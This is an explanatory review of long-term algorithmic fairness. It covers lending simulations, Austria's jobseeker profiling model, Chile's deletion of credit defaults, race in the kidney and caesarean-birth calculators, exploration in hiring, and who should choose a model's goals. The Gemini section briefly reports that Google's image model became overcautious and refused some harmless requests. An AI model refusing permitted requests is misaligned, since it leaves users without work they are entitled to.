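Equality of opportunity made little difference because the lender satisfied it early. The penalty then faded, and the lender went back to pursuing profit. Men kept applying more than women and ended up with four times as many loans per person. A rule that covers only applicants cannot help women who have given up applying. A penalty on the wealth gap kept affecting the lender's decisions because the gap would otherwise have kept reopening. That penalty cost the lender about a third of its profit.

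Palit and colleagues conclude that lenders should aim at equal outcomes rather than equal decisions. Their result shows that one can occur without the other. But in their simulator, a borrower who defaults is no poorer than before, so lending widely can hurt only the lender. This removes the danger that Liu and colleagues identified. The lender also needs to understand its own effect on applicants. A learning algorithm that ignored this effect overshot when set to equalise wealth, and women gained about five times as much as men.

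### When a fairer policy also pays the lender

A bank that lends to people below its usual threshold loses money on them at first, but may recover some of it when they return as better customers. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) work out when a fairer policy becomes better for the lender too.

Suppose a bank breaks even on an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying, and repaying would raise this chance to 90%. If the applicant repays, the bank can expect to earn 0.5 on the next loan. If the applicant defaults, the bank can refuse them next time and lose nothing more. Accepting this applicant is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the bank in the next round, and refusing them is worth nothing. The same reasoning applies to applicants just below 80%. Valdrighi and colleagues consider a lender that gives fairness little or no weight. They prove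 that if accepting such applicants leaves them in a better state for the lender than refusing them would, some fairer policy will later serve both the lender and the worse-off group at least as well as the lender's current policy, and serve one of them better.

This holds without further conditions if fairness means improving the position of the worst-off group. Valdrighi and colleagues call this standard Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls. A lender can meet it without refusing anyone it used to accept. If fairness means closing the gap between groups, the lender may also turn away good customers from the better-off group, and its gains on one group must then exceed its losses on the other.

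In simulations with American credit data, Valdrighi and colleagues kept the gain of 75 points for a repaid loan and the loss of 150 for a default. Under the Rawlsian standard, the score that Black applicants needed started at about 655, and until it had dropped to about 580, every policy was worse than some fairer one. That point moved to about 550 when a repaid loan added 150 points, and to about 620 when it added 37.5. The threshold for white applicants stayed the same. When the lender instead tried to close the gap between the groups, it raised the threshold for white applicants, who were 88% of the population, and its later losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

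These comparisons count the lender's results only when applicants return, not its losses on their first loans. When both rounds are counted, lending to someone with a 75% chance of repaying is still worthwhile if repayment would raise that chance to 90%, because the lender expects to lose 0.25 now and gain 0.375 later. Lending to B's lower band is not worthwhile, because the lender expects to lose 1.5 now and gain only 0.25 in the next round.

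A lender's results can also improve while its borrowers become worse off. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which repayment never raised a borrower's score but default lowered it by 150. They judged one lender by its profit and another by its accuracy, which counts refusing someone who would have repaid as an error. As the lenders accepted more Black applicants, more of those applicants defaulted and their chances of repaying later fell. Accuracy improved, because people who have become very unlikely to repay are easy to classify, but profit did not. Rising accuracy after a fairness reform could therefore be a result of harm to borrowers.

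### How long a lender must wait

*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) studies lenders that can wait much longer. It defines the price of fairness as the share of maximum profit that a lender loses by keeping the gap between two groups' average scores within a set limit. In a single round, this price can approach 100%, even when the groups are almost identical. For example, if the only profitable applicants are a few people in group A, lending to them opens a gap and refusing them removes all the profit.

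For lending over many rounds, Jabbari and Wang recommend an "investment policy" of lending to everyone whose score should rise on average, even if the lender expects an initial loss on them. Scores have a maximum, which members of both groups eventually reach if they keep repaying. The gap between the groups then closes, their members become the best possible customers, and the price of fairness is close to zero in the long run. In a simulation of a million people over 100 rounds, this policy narrowed the gap and earned more than maximising each round's profit.

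But the proof needs strong assumptions. In the main version, people who qualify for loans must almost never default. If scores run from 0 to 100 and the groups differ by 10 points, their default rate must be far below 10%, so even the upper band in the lending example would be too risky. Each success must also cut the chance of failure by at least two-thirds. And the policy never lends to people whose scores would be expected to fall on average, which includes 75 of B's 100 applicants, so the limit on the gap must be loose enough to allow their exclusion. Jabbari and Wang have shown that a patient lender can be fair with little loss among people who are already likely to succeed, a much narrower group than the people reformers worry about.

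A patient bank could help the lower band too if a single repayment improved a borrower's prospects enough. Suppose that lower-band borrowers who repay move to the upper band and stay there until they default, after which the bank refuses them. The bank would recover its initial loss of 1.5 after nine further rounds of loans to those who repaid. The average score of everyone who received a first loan would recover sooner, after two more rounds. But the average would not show that half of them had defaulted on that first loan and lost access to credit. There is also little reason to think that repaying one loan raises a person's chance of repaying the next from 50% to 90%, since some who repay were always safer risks.

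### Gaps that open by chance

Equality may also fail to last even when nobody treats anyone unfairly. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) models two identical groups competing for college places over many generations. The college admits well-prepared applicants first, regardless of group. Most of those who attend produce a well-prepared next generation, while few of those turned away do.

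If attendance is the only link between generations, any gap eventually closes. When there are places for 30% of the population and attending gives a 90% chance of a well-prepared next generation, the share of well-prepared people settles at 27% in both groups. On average, up to 90% of a gap remains after each generation, so halving it can take seven generations. New gaps also keep appearing by chance. When there are places for only 10% and each group has ten members, all the well-prepared people may at some point belong to one group. With 100 members in each group, the largest gap over 100 generations is still about half the maximum possible. Chance matters little in groups as large as a country's university applicants, but it could matter for promotions in a small firm.

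Pokharel and colleagues then add a small network effect. Members of the leading group who miss college get an extra chance of success, for instance because relatives can recommend them for jobs. An extra 3 percentage points is enough to make the gap permanent. At 15 points, with the same 30% of places, the other group eventually disappears from the college. Simulations with a continuous measure of ability gave similar results, and adding places weakened the effect but did not remove it.

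This weakens Hu and Chen's hope that the rule could be temporary, because equality achieved once will break down as soon as luck puts one group ahead. The two models differ in what they assume about networks. In Hu and Chen's model, each group benefits from its own record, so a group that catches up is no longer at a disadvantage. In Pokharel and colleagues' model, only the leading group gets the extra help, however small its lead. Real networks probably fall between the two. A group with slightly fewer graduates than another still has many who can help, so the permanent separation may result partly from the second model's all-or-nothing advantage.

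### Black employment after the rules stopped applying

The best-known field evidence on whether imposed equality lasts comes from American employers. An executive order required firms with sizeable federal contracts to take affirmative action from 1965 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In practice, firms had to set hiring goals and try to meet them. The rules began to apply when a firm won a contract and stopped applying when it was no longer a contractor. *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017), by the economist Conrad Miller, uses records from 1978 to 2004 to compare workplaces before and after these changes.

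Five years after a workplace first came under the rules, the Black share of its employees was 0.8 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. In a workplace of 500 people, that is four more Black employees. The share kept growing after the rules no longer applied to the workplace. If employers had complied only by hiring people they considered unsuitable, they would presumably have stopped once they could.

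Miller argues that better screening is part of the explanation. A firm that has to find good Black candidates has a reason to improve how it recruits and assesses people, for example by setting up a personnel department or testing applicants. Once it has paid for this, it has little reason to go back. Unlike the mechanisms in Coate and Loury's or Hu and Chen's models, this one requires no change in the workers. The rules led employers to correct their own poor information, and Liu and colleagues expect equality rules to do most good in that situation.

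The results are evidence against the claim that temporary measures never have lasting effects, but they don't settle much of the argument. The effect was small, and the rules set goals instead of strict quotas, so they were less likely to produce a patronising equilibrium. Firms that stop being contractors may differ from others in ways the comparison misses. Black employees may also have recommended friends and relatives, in which case a network effect like the one Pokharel and colleagues describe would have helped a disadvantaged group. The records cover only how many people had jobs, not whether workers trained more or ended up better off. A job may also differ from a loan in an important way, because someone who loses a job after a year keeps the wages and experience, while someone who defaults is left with damaged credit.

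### The number that decides the answer

The models differ most in what happens to people who are accepted and then fail. Suppose the bank makes 50 additional loans to B's lower band. If a default lowers a borrower's score by 150 points, B's average score falls by 18.75 points. If it lowers the score by 75, the average doesn't change. If a default has no effect, as Palit and colleagues assume about wealth, the average rises by 18.75 points. The same lending policy, based on the same forecasts, can therefore widen the gap, leave it unchanged or narrow it.

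Liu and colleagues chose their figures of 75 and 150 to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from borrowers' outcomes. Eight years later, Valdrighi and colleagues used the same two numbers in their main simulation. A credit score is also a poor measure of how someone's life is going. A default lowers the score because lenders treat defaults as a warning, but the borrower may care more about having kept a car and a job, or having lost a home.

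Institutions could use their own records to estimate the long-term effects of their decisions. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, point out that earlier methods assumed these effects were already known. They propose that a bank record something like each applicant's savings two years after its decision, and use this to estimate how people would fare under a different model. Their algorithm recommends a new model only if the estimate shows with high confidence that the protected group will do well enough. Otherwise, it reports that it has found no solution. Like any method that relies on records, it can estimate the effects only of decisions that the bank has sometimes made.

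The bank must also follow the people it refuses. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that equal results among accepted people do not guarantee equal results overall. For example, the measured gap in equality of opportunity is always zero among accepted people, because their acceptance rate is 100% in every group.

An experiment could settle the matter for borrowers whose interests conflict with the bank's. The bank could take applicants with a 70% chance of repaying, choose at random which of them get loans, and compare both groups later. If scores typically varied by about 100 points around the average, the bank would need about 2,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 7.5 points. That would cost about 1,400 units in expected losses on the loans, plus the expense of tracing everyone. Another difficulty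 is that, as Weber and colleagues acknowledge, their guarantees hold only if the world has not changed since the bank collected its data. That becomes less likely the longer a bank waits to see the effects of its loans.

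## What happened when institutions followed or set aside the record

The designers of a simulation choose how much its lenders gain or lose, so what happened at real institutions matters more. Austria's employment service built a scoring system on an accurate record of who finds work. Chile deleted part of its credit records. American doctors dropped race from two medical formulas, although it had fitted the data. Three economists estimated what a large company would have gained by interviewing people about whom it had little data.

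### Austria's forecasts for jobseekers

In 2016 Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began to develop a model to estimate each jobseeker's chance of finding work, hoping to spend its training money more effectively. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) describes a short-term target of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months and a long-term target of at least 180 days within two years. People with more than a 66% chance of meeting the short-term target went into a high group, those with less than a 25% chance of meeting the long-term target went into a low group, and everyone else went into a middle group. The AMS planned to spend most of its expensive programmes on the middle group, leave the high group largely to find work on their own, and offer the low group cheaper support from outside organisations.

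The model adds up a coefficient for each of a person's traits and converts the total, *s*, into a probability, 1/(1 + *e*^−*s*). The published short-term equation starts from a total of 0.10, which gives a probability of 52%. These figures are for an Austrian man under 30 with only compulsory schooling, a service job, a steady work history, good health and a favourable local labour market. The table shows how his chance would change if he differed in one respect.

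| Difference from the starting case | Coefficient | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | −0.14 | 49% |
| Woman with care duties | −0.14 and −0.15 | 45% |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 35% |
| Health impairment | −0.67 | 36% |
| Little recent employment | −0.74 | 35% |
| Completed apprenticeship | +0.28 | 59% |

The model counted care duties only for women, and it had a negative coefficient for being a woman. Both caused an outcry when the equation became public.

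In a letter to Austria's equal treatment ombud, *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), the chairman of the AMS said that the model's coefficients only reflected what had happened in the labour market. Care duties had lowered women's chances of finding work but not men's, while among the long-term unemployed, being a woman raised the score. At least 80% of people in the high group met the short-term target, and at least 85% of those in the low group failed to meet the long-term one. Advisers could overrule the model. In a trial comparison, they agreed with it in three out of four cases and tended to be slightly more pessimistic when they disagreed.

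A lower score could also bring a jobseeker more help. One example is a man under 30 from another EU country who has finished an apprenticeship, works in production and otherwise matches the starting case. He scores 67%, which puts him in the high group. A woman with the same record scores 64% and goes into the middle group, where the AMS meant to spend the most. According to the letter, women were over-represented in that group and under-represented in the other two.

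In *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, Allhutter and colleagues (2020) examined the official documents and rejected the claim that the system merely mirrored a "harsh reality". They noted that the AMS was allowed to collect data on how employers recruit but built the model almost entirely from facts about jobseekers. If employers avoid hiring mothers, this appears in the model as a disadvantage of being a mother. The AMS could also get almost any accuracy figure it wanted for the high and low groups by moving the cut-offs so that doubtful cases fell into the middle group.

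Their most serious worry was a feedback loop. People in the low group would get less training, so fewer would find work, and the next version of the model would rate people like them lower still. If the AMS did help them, its forecasts would look less accurate. The AMS had answered concerns about women partly by citing a policy of giving them half its funding, but the government had since dropped that requirement. The argument is sound as a warning, but it isn't evidence that anyone lost a job, because the AMS had only tested the system and never made its use compulsory.

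### An accurate forecast of the wrong thing

The plan assumed that expensive programmes do little for people with poor prospects. Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen*. They reconstructed the scores that people unemployed between 2014 and 2017 would have received, then compared participants in four kinds of programme with similar non-participants over up to five years.

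Wage subsidies and temporary jobs in social enterprises helped the low group more than the middle group. Training courses added more days of work in the middle group, but the proportional gain was larger in the low group. Subsidies for course fees had about the same absolute effect in both groups. So moving money to the middle group would probably not have made the spending more effective.

Eppel and colleagues suspect that the AMS looked at how many people had jobs after a programme instead of how many had jobs because of it. The doctors in the radiotherapy example made the same mistake. Suppose that 60 of 100 people in the middle group have jobs afterwards, and 55 would have had jobs anyway. In the low group, 25 of 100 have jobs, and 15 would have had them anyway. More people in the middle group have jobs, but the programme helped only five of them, compared with ten in the low group.

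Vienna's Chamber of Labour and the Austrian trade union federation, which both represent workers, paid for the study. Participants may also have been more motivated than the people Eppel and colleagues matched them with, but that difference would have to be larger in the low group than in the middle group to explain the results.

A second test found that the model, unexpectedly, rated women's chances too high relative to men's. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the model's version for young adults and applied it to records of 678 jobseekers under 25 in Vienna. The model classified only 67% of the test cases correctly, and half of the people it rated as having high chances did not find enough work to meet the target. Women in this sample found work more often than men, by 9 percentage points, but the share rated as having high chances was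 19 points larger among women than among men. Among jobseekers who would not find work, women were therefore more likely than men to miss out on priority for support.

There were only about 200 test cases, and results for young people in Vienna may not hold for older jobseekers elsewhere. Still, they show that the sign of a coefficient is a poor guide to who loses help. Critics had objected that the model underrated women, but in this test women lost help because it overrated them.

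### Five years in the Austrian courts

In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority prohibited the system from the start of 2021, when the AMS had planned to make it compulsory. The Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS in December 2020. The country's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), overturned that judgment and sent the case back. The European Court of Justice had just ruled in a credit-scoring case that a score can count as an automated decision if the person who formally decides relies on it heavily.

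On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) explains that the court found no prohibited automated decision, because advisers were fully free to depart from the score. The authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* adds that people in the low group could still use 90% to 95% of support measures, but not the expensive specialist training.

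The ruling came too late to save the system. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had deleted it and its data in 2020, losing development work worth about €2.5 million, and that the agency's head said it would not revive the project. The ruling concerned data protection and the role of advisers, so it also left the original complaint unanswered. Catherine Barnard, a discrimination lawyer at Cambridge, had told Kayser-Bril (2019) for *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* that the advisers' discretion would be no defence under EU law against a charge of sex discrimination.

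### Chile's deleted defaults

In 2012 Chile ordered credit bureaus to stop reporting past defaults for 2.8 million people who had defaulted on relatively small amounts. These people made up 21% of the country's adults and, according to *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information*, about 67% of borrowers in default. Banks could no longer tell them apart from similar applicants who had always repaid, so they had to give both groups the same risk estimate.

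In the lending example, suppose 100 applicants look identical except that 20 of them have defaulted before. The 80 with clean records each have a 90% chance of repaying, and the other 20 each have a 50% chance. A bank that can see the defaults lends only to the 80 and expects a profit of 40. After the deletion, the bank estimates that every applicant has an 82% chance of repaying. That is above its threshold of 80%, so it lends to all 100, including the 20 it would have refused, and its expected profit falls to 10.

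But if 30 of the 100 have defaulted, the estimate for everyone is 78% and the bank lends to nobody. The 70 people with clean records lose their loans and the defaulters gain nothing. A real bank can also raise its interest rate or offer smaller loans, but the people with clean records still get worse terms because the bank can no longer tell them apart from the defaulters.

Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, measured the effects of the deletion. They had access to the deleted records, so they could predict each person's risk of default with and without them. The difference between the two predictions showed how much the deletion had made that person look less or more risky to lenders. They then used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in borrowing among people the policy affected with the change among others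 over the same period.

Borrowing rose by 11.8% among people whose predicted risk fell because of the deletion, and fell by 6.4% among those whose predicted risk rose. Total borrowing fell by 3.5%. If these two groups accounted for all of the borrowing, about 84% of it must have come from the group whose predicted risk rose.

The largest changes on both sides were among poorer people with short borrowing histories. A clean record had been one of the few ways they could show a bank that they were good borrowers. The policy therefore moved credit largely from poor people who had repaid to poor people who had not. Seth Zimmerman, one of the researchers, says in Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People's Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that policies restricting information often "hurt the kinds of people you intend to help".

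Under several assumptions about how banks set prices, Liberman and colleagues also estimated that the deletion lowered total surplus, the benefit that borrowers and lenders get from loans after costs. In that total, a peso of benefit counts the same whoever receives it. Someone could accept a smaller total to give people a second chance after an illness or a lost job. But much of the loss fell on people with the same low incomes who had paid their debts, and a government loan guarantee would have avoided that.

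A smaller deletion in the United States had milder effects. In 2017 the credit bureaus removed public records other than bankruptcies from consumers' files. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* estimates that, a year later, people whose records were removed were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card and 0.5 points more likely to have a car loan. Their card limits and card debt both rose by 6%. Here too, lenders judged people partly by the group they appeared to belong to. Among people who had never had a record, credit shifted from those in parts of the market where records had been common to those in parts where they had been rare.

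Employers who can't see part of an applicant's record can replace it with a worse guess. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent fictitious applications to American employers before and after laws stopped them from asking about criminal convictions on application forms. Among employers that had to remove the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws and 43% more afterwards. Some employers seem to have used race to guess who had a conviction.

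### Race in the kidney equation

Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. In American studies, Black participants had better kidney function on average than other participants with the same creatinine level. For this reason, an equation that many laboratories used from 2009 multiplied Black patients' estimates by 1.159. Researchers once attributed the difference to muscle mass, on weak evidence.

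The multiplier mattered because American patients who are not yet on dialysis start to build up waiting time for a donor kidney only when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 (in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size). For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.8 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation gives 17.4 if he is white and 20.2 if he is Black, so his waiting time begins only if he is white. A 2021 equation that leaves out race gives 18.5 in either case.

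Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed the new equation, tested it on patients whose kidney function other researchers had measured directly. The table shows the median error.

| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 equation without the multiplier | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 equation, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

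The worry about lost accuracy is therefore justified. The typical error for Black patients changed direction but stayed about the same size, while the error for everyone else grew. The difference between the two groups' errors rose from 3.2 to 7.5. An estimate that is too low can lead doctors to prescribe too little of a drug or turn away a healthy kidney donor, and one that is too high can delay a diagnosis.

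Either equation is accurate enough for many purposes, with at least 85% of estimates falling within 30% of the measured value. The choice was largely about which errors to accept, and doctors had reason to think that missing kidney disease in Black patients was the worse one, since Black patients develop kidney failure far more often than white patients. The researchers also found they could avoid much of this conflict by adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, which made equations without race more accurate and narrowed the difference between the groups. As with the bank's rent records, better information allowed equal treatment with less loss of accuracy.

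A joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended the new equation in 2021. The equation estimates patients' current kidney function, so its results can be checked against direct measurements. A fair-world model, by contrast, would have made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier than they were, which would have delayed treatment. For the same reason, fair-world scores would have led the hospital cost tool to misdirect care.

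### Giving back lost waiting time

The new equation did not help people who had already waited too long, so from January 2023 the national transplant network required hospitals to review their Black patients' old test results. If the equation without race would have put a patient at 20 or below at an earlier date, the hospital had to apply to backdate the patient's waiting time to that date. By March 2024, more than 14,000 Black patients had gained an average of about two years of waiting time, according to the United Network for Organ Sharing, which runs the system.

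This was a large benefit, because many Americans wait three to five years for a kidney from a deceased donor. But the correction did not create more kidneys, so moving one patient up the list made others wait longer. They had done nothing wrong, and some were Black patients whose old tests were missing or did not qualify. The defence of the correction is that the patients who now waited longer had been ahead only because a formula had held others back.

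The strength of that defence depends partly on the errors in the table. On average, the old equation made Black patients look healthier than they were, so an accurate test would have given them part of the two years. But the equation hospitals used for the correction makes them look sicker than they were by about the same amount, so some patients may have gained more time than direct measurement would have justified. These errors are averages over all levels of kidney function and show less about patients near 20, where the decision is made. Few hospitals could have made a more accurate correction, because they had rarely measured these patients' kidney function directly and cannot do so retroactively.

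The repair also had to take race into account, because a hospital could not find the patients whom the multiplier had delayed without knowing which patients it had been applied to. Each person had to show an old test result that qualified, so the repair did not give a group a lower threshold.

### The calculator for birth after a caesarean

Women who have had a caesarean can often choose between another one and trying for a vaginal birth. In 2007, American researchers published a calculator that estimated the chance that an attempt would succeed. Like the Austrian model, it added up coefficients, including −0.67 for Black women and −0.68 for Hispanic women. The estimate was 75% for a 30-year-old white woman with a body mass index of 25, no earlier vaginal birth and no recurring medical reason for a caesarean. It was 60% for a Black or Hispanic woman of the same age, body mass index and history.

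Such a difference could change the advice a woman got. American guidance suggested that women with at least a 60% to 70% chance of a successful vaginal birth have no more complications if they attempt one than if they plan another caesarean. An obstetrician who used 70% as a rough cut-off would have encouraged the white woman to try and discouraged the others.

The variable fitted the data, but the researchers left out marital status and type of health insurance, which their study had found also predicted success. Accuracy alone cannot explain the choice, just as it cannot explain why life insurers charged by race and not by sex. Whether an attempt succeeds depends partly on when doctors decide to stop it and operate, so the lower success rates may have reflected how hospitals acted as well as the health of women.

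In 2021 the calculator's developers replaced race and ethnicity with a question about treatment for high blood pressure. The AUC was about 0.75 before and after, so the new version ranked women about as well as the old one. This is a much easier case than the kidney equation, because the developers found a medical fact that was about as useful for prediction.

But equal AUCs don't show whether each group now gets correct estimates. If Black women's attempts at vaginal birth still fail more often than the new calculator predicts, some will agree to an attempt because their estimate is too high, and an emergency caesarean during labour is riskier than a planned one. If hospitals had been too quick to operate on Black women, higher estimates might help to change that. Counting how many women attempt a vaginal birth would not distinguish these possibilities. Hospitals would also have to compare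 complications among women with similar medical histories before and after changing calculators.

### Interviewing people the record says little about

A company that screens job applications with an ordinary predictive model selects people who resemble those it hired before. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) instead treats hiring as a contextual bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler with many slot machines has to divide his time between the one that has paid best so far and others he has hardly tried. If he never tries the others, he won't learn whether one of them pays better.

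Their algorithm gives each applicant a score with two parts:

score = estimated chance of being hired + exploration bonus

The bonus is larger when the company has little experience of similar people. According to HR Dive, traits such as an unusual college major, a different location or an uncommon work history can earn one.

Suppose the bonus is 20 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of similar people the company has interviewed. The company has interviewed 400 applicants of a common type and hired 12% of them, so the next one scores 12 + 1 = 13. It has interviewed only four of a rare type, and its model estimates their chance of being hired at 8%. The next one scores 8 + 10 = 18 and gets the interview. If the estimate stays at 8%, the bonus falls to 5 once the company has interviewed 16 of them, and the company then goes back to preferring the common type. If the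 rare type turns out to succeed 20% of the time, the company will keep interviewing them even without a bonus.

Li and colleagues compared this method with algorithms that favored applicants who resembled past successes, using applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. About 10% of the applicants the company's recruiters chose to interview were Black or Hispanic. The algorithm with a bonus would have more than doubled that share, while those without one would have cut it to 5% or less. Both kinds picked applicants who were more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose.

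The company did not use these algorithms, and it had never interviewed many of the people they picked. To estimate how those people would have done, Li and colleagues relied partly on differences in leniency between recruiters, since chance largely determined which recruiter read an application. Applicants who got through only because they had a lenient recruiter show how people the company usually rejected would do at interview. This is better evidence than a simulation with invented applicants, but weaker than a trial in which the company followed the algorithm.

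The measure of quality could also be biased. An applicant counted as a success if the company made an offer and the applicant accepted. If the interviewers were prejudiced, a group could do badly on this measure however able its members were, and the algorithm would learn to stop choosing them. Exploration gives a company more labels without correcting this bias.

The method assumes no particular result. The bonus would have favoured any group that was rare in the company's records, and it would have faded if the new evidence was disappointing. This distinguishes it from a quota and from the altered records of fair-world training. The method can also pick up changes in the world. When Li and colleagues simulated changes over time in the quality of applicants from different groups, the algorithm with a bonus learned about them more effectively. A bank could use a similar method to address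 the selective labels problem.

Exploration puts some applicants at a disadvantage. Someone from a familiar university with a slightly better estimate may miss an interview because the company already knows a lot about people like them. They could reasonably complain that they lost the interview so the company could learn about others. The complaint would be stronger if the other applicant had received a bonus for race itself, which American law might treat much like a lower threshold. But a missed interview is a much smaller loss than a defaulted loan or a delayed transplant, so hiring is a good place to explore.

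### Where the cases part

None of these institutions trained a model on the outcomes expected in a fairer world. Their experience is therefore evidence about changing the information a model may use or what people do with its output, but it provides little evidence about how a fair-world model would perform in practice.

The results depended heavily on what replaced the removed information. Chile's banks got no substitute for the deleted defaults, so they relied on cruder guesses about poor people with short credit histories. The birth calculator's developers replaced race with a medical fact and lost almost no accuracy. For the kidney equation, the outcome depended on whether a hospital also paid for the cystatin C test. People who want to remove a predictor because it is unjust should therefore ask what decision-makers will use instead, because the replacement may harm the same group.

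The cases also differ in how easily anyone could discover a mistake. A hospital can measure a patient's kidney function directly, and a company can see how its unusual applicants do at interview. A Chilean bank could not tell which of its refused applicants had always repaid. In Austria, comparing people who received wage subsidies with similar people who did not showed that the subsidies helped the low group most. Four years of checking forecasts against outcomes would have kept confirming that this group rarely found work, without revealing the effect of the subsidies.

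## Who may choose the future a model aims at

A comparison of similar jobseekers could show whom Austria's wage subsidies helped most, but someone would still have to decide whom the AMS ought to help. Proposals for aspirational models often leave open who should make that decision. Chasalow and Levy observe that the world may not be as "we" wish it to be, but add that "we" is "a bit deceptive here", because people disagree about which outcomes are desirable and whether it is right to predict people's futures at all.

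### Developers, institutions, the public and the courts

Developers have the most practical claim to this choice. They know how the model works, they can act before it harms anyone, and one correction reaches every customer. They also make such choices whether or not anyone has authorised them to. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) points out that authority begins before any decision about a person, when a system turns need into a predicted cost or merit into a score. But nobody elected the developers, and most of them never meet the people their models affect.

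The institution that uses the model knows more about its own purposes and bears some of the losses from the model's mistakes. A bank loses money when it lends too freely but loses much less when it refuses someone who would have repaid, so its incentives protect it better than they protect applicants. An institution's claim to choose the future the model aims at is strongest where a rejected applicant can go to a competitor, and weakest where people have no alternative, as with a court or a public employment service.

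The people a model affects often know things that the records leave out, such as which employers refuse to hire them. In 2019 Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tested whether such people could design an algorithm themselves. They worked with a charity that matches donated food with organisations that need it. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a model of their own priorities, partly by choosing between pairs of possible recipients, and the algorithm then combined their models by vote. Participants felt that the models represented their beliefs, and the distribution of donations improved. The setting was favourable, though, because everyone wanted to feed people and nobody stood to lose money.

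In a larger experiment with a commercial chatbot, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a language model, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reported that this model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and was about as good at language and mathematics. The public influenced the model, but Anthropic decided whom to invite, how to turn votes into training material and whether to use the model.

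Chasalow and Levy warn of "participation-washing", in which consultation makes a system look legitimate without giving the people consulted any power over it. They also say it is difficult to decide who counts as affected. Suppose the bank in the lending example asks people to vote on 50 extra loans to B's lower band, which would turn the bank's profit of 50 into a loss of 25. A vote limited to B's applicants would let them spend the shareholders' money, while shareholders voting alone could ignore the 25 people who would have repaid. If everyone votes, someone must still decide whether B's members should have votes in proportion to their numbers, or more to make up for past exclusion. People who share a group's traits also aren't always its best representatives, since a lawyer from outside the group may protect its rights more effectively.

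Legislatures can set a goal for everybody, and voters can remove the legislators. Legislatures can also spread the cost through taxes, which no bank can do. But a majority may accept an injustice to a minority, and firms can evade a law they dislike, as the life insurers did when they stopped seeking Black customers. Courts can protect people the majority ignores, as the Supreme Court did in *Manhart*, but they are badly placed to choose a goal because they rule on particular complaints, usually years later. Austria's courts were still considering the AMS model in 2025, five years after the agency had deleted it.

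Several parties could share the choice of which future a model aims at. A legislature could forbid certain distinctions and fund certain goals, an institution could choose its own policy within those limits, applicants could contest the results, and courts could hear their appeals. This works reasonably well for a bank or a hospital, where the model's purpose is known in advance. It works less well for a general-purpose model, because its developer has to choose default answers to millions of requests that no legislature has considered.

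### What Gemini drew

One such choice became public in February 2024, just after Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to generate pictures of people. According to MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024), users who asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era got a racially diverse group, and Gemini showed some of the American Founding Fathers as non-white. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) also lists Vikings and female popes among the examples. Critics accused Google of downplaying or ignoring white people, and Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people within weeks of the launch.

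Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Gemini's users come from all over the world, so someone who asks for football players may want to see a range of people. Google had tuned the feature to show a range, but had not allowed for requests where that was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than the company intended and refused some harmless requests.

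Raghavan apologised for the historical errors and defended the original aim, which raises a separate question. Almost everyone agrees that a picture of Nazi-era soldiers should resemble the real ones, but no fact determines what a group of football players should look like when the user doesn't specify. In those cases, Google had made an aspirational choice on behalf of its users. Many of them learned of the policy only because some of the results were absurd, and it might have gone unnoticed for years if Google had changed only the pictures of football players.

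Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how much such instructions reduce historical accuracy in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They assembled 756 cases, each listing a historical event, a group that took part, and the races or sexes present in that group. They asked the image generators DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion to draw each group with and without an instruction to show diverse people. They then used a face classifier to check whether each picture correctly included or omitted each of seven racial categories. The table gives results for DALL-E 3.

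| Request | Correct judgements about which races were present | Racial groups shown beyond the real number |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about diversity | 65% | 1.3 |
| Instruction to show diverse racial groups | 57% | 2.0 |
| Same instruction, with facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 69% | 1.0 |
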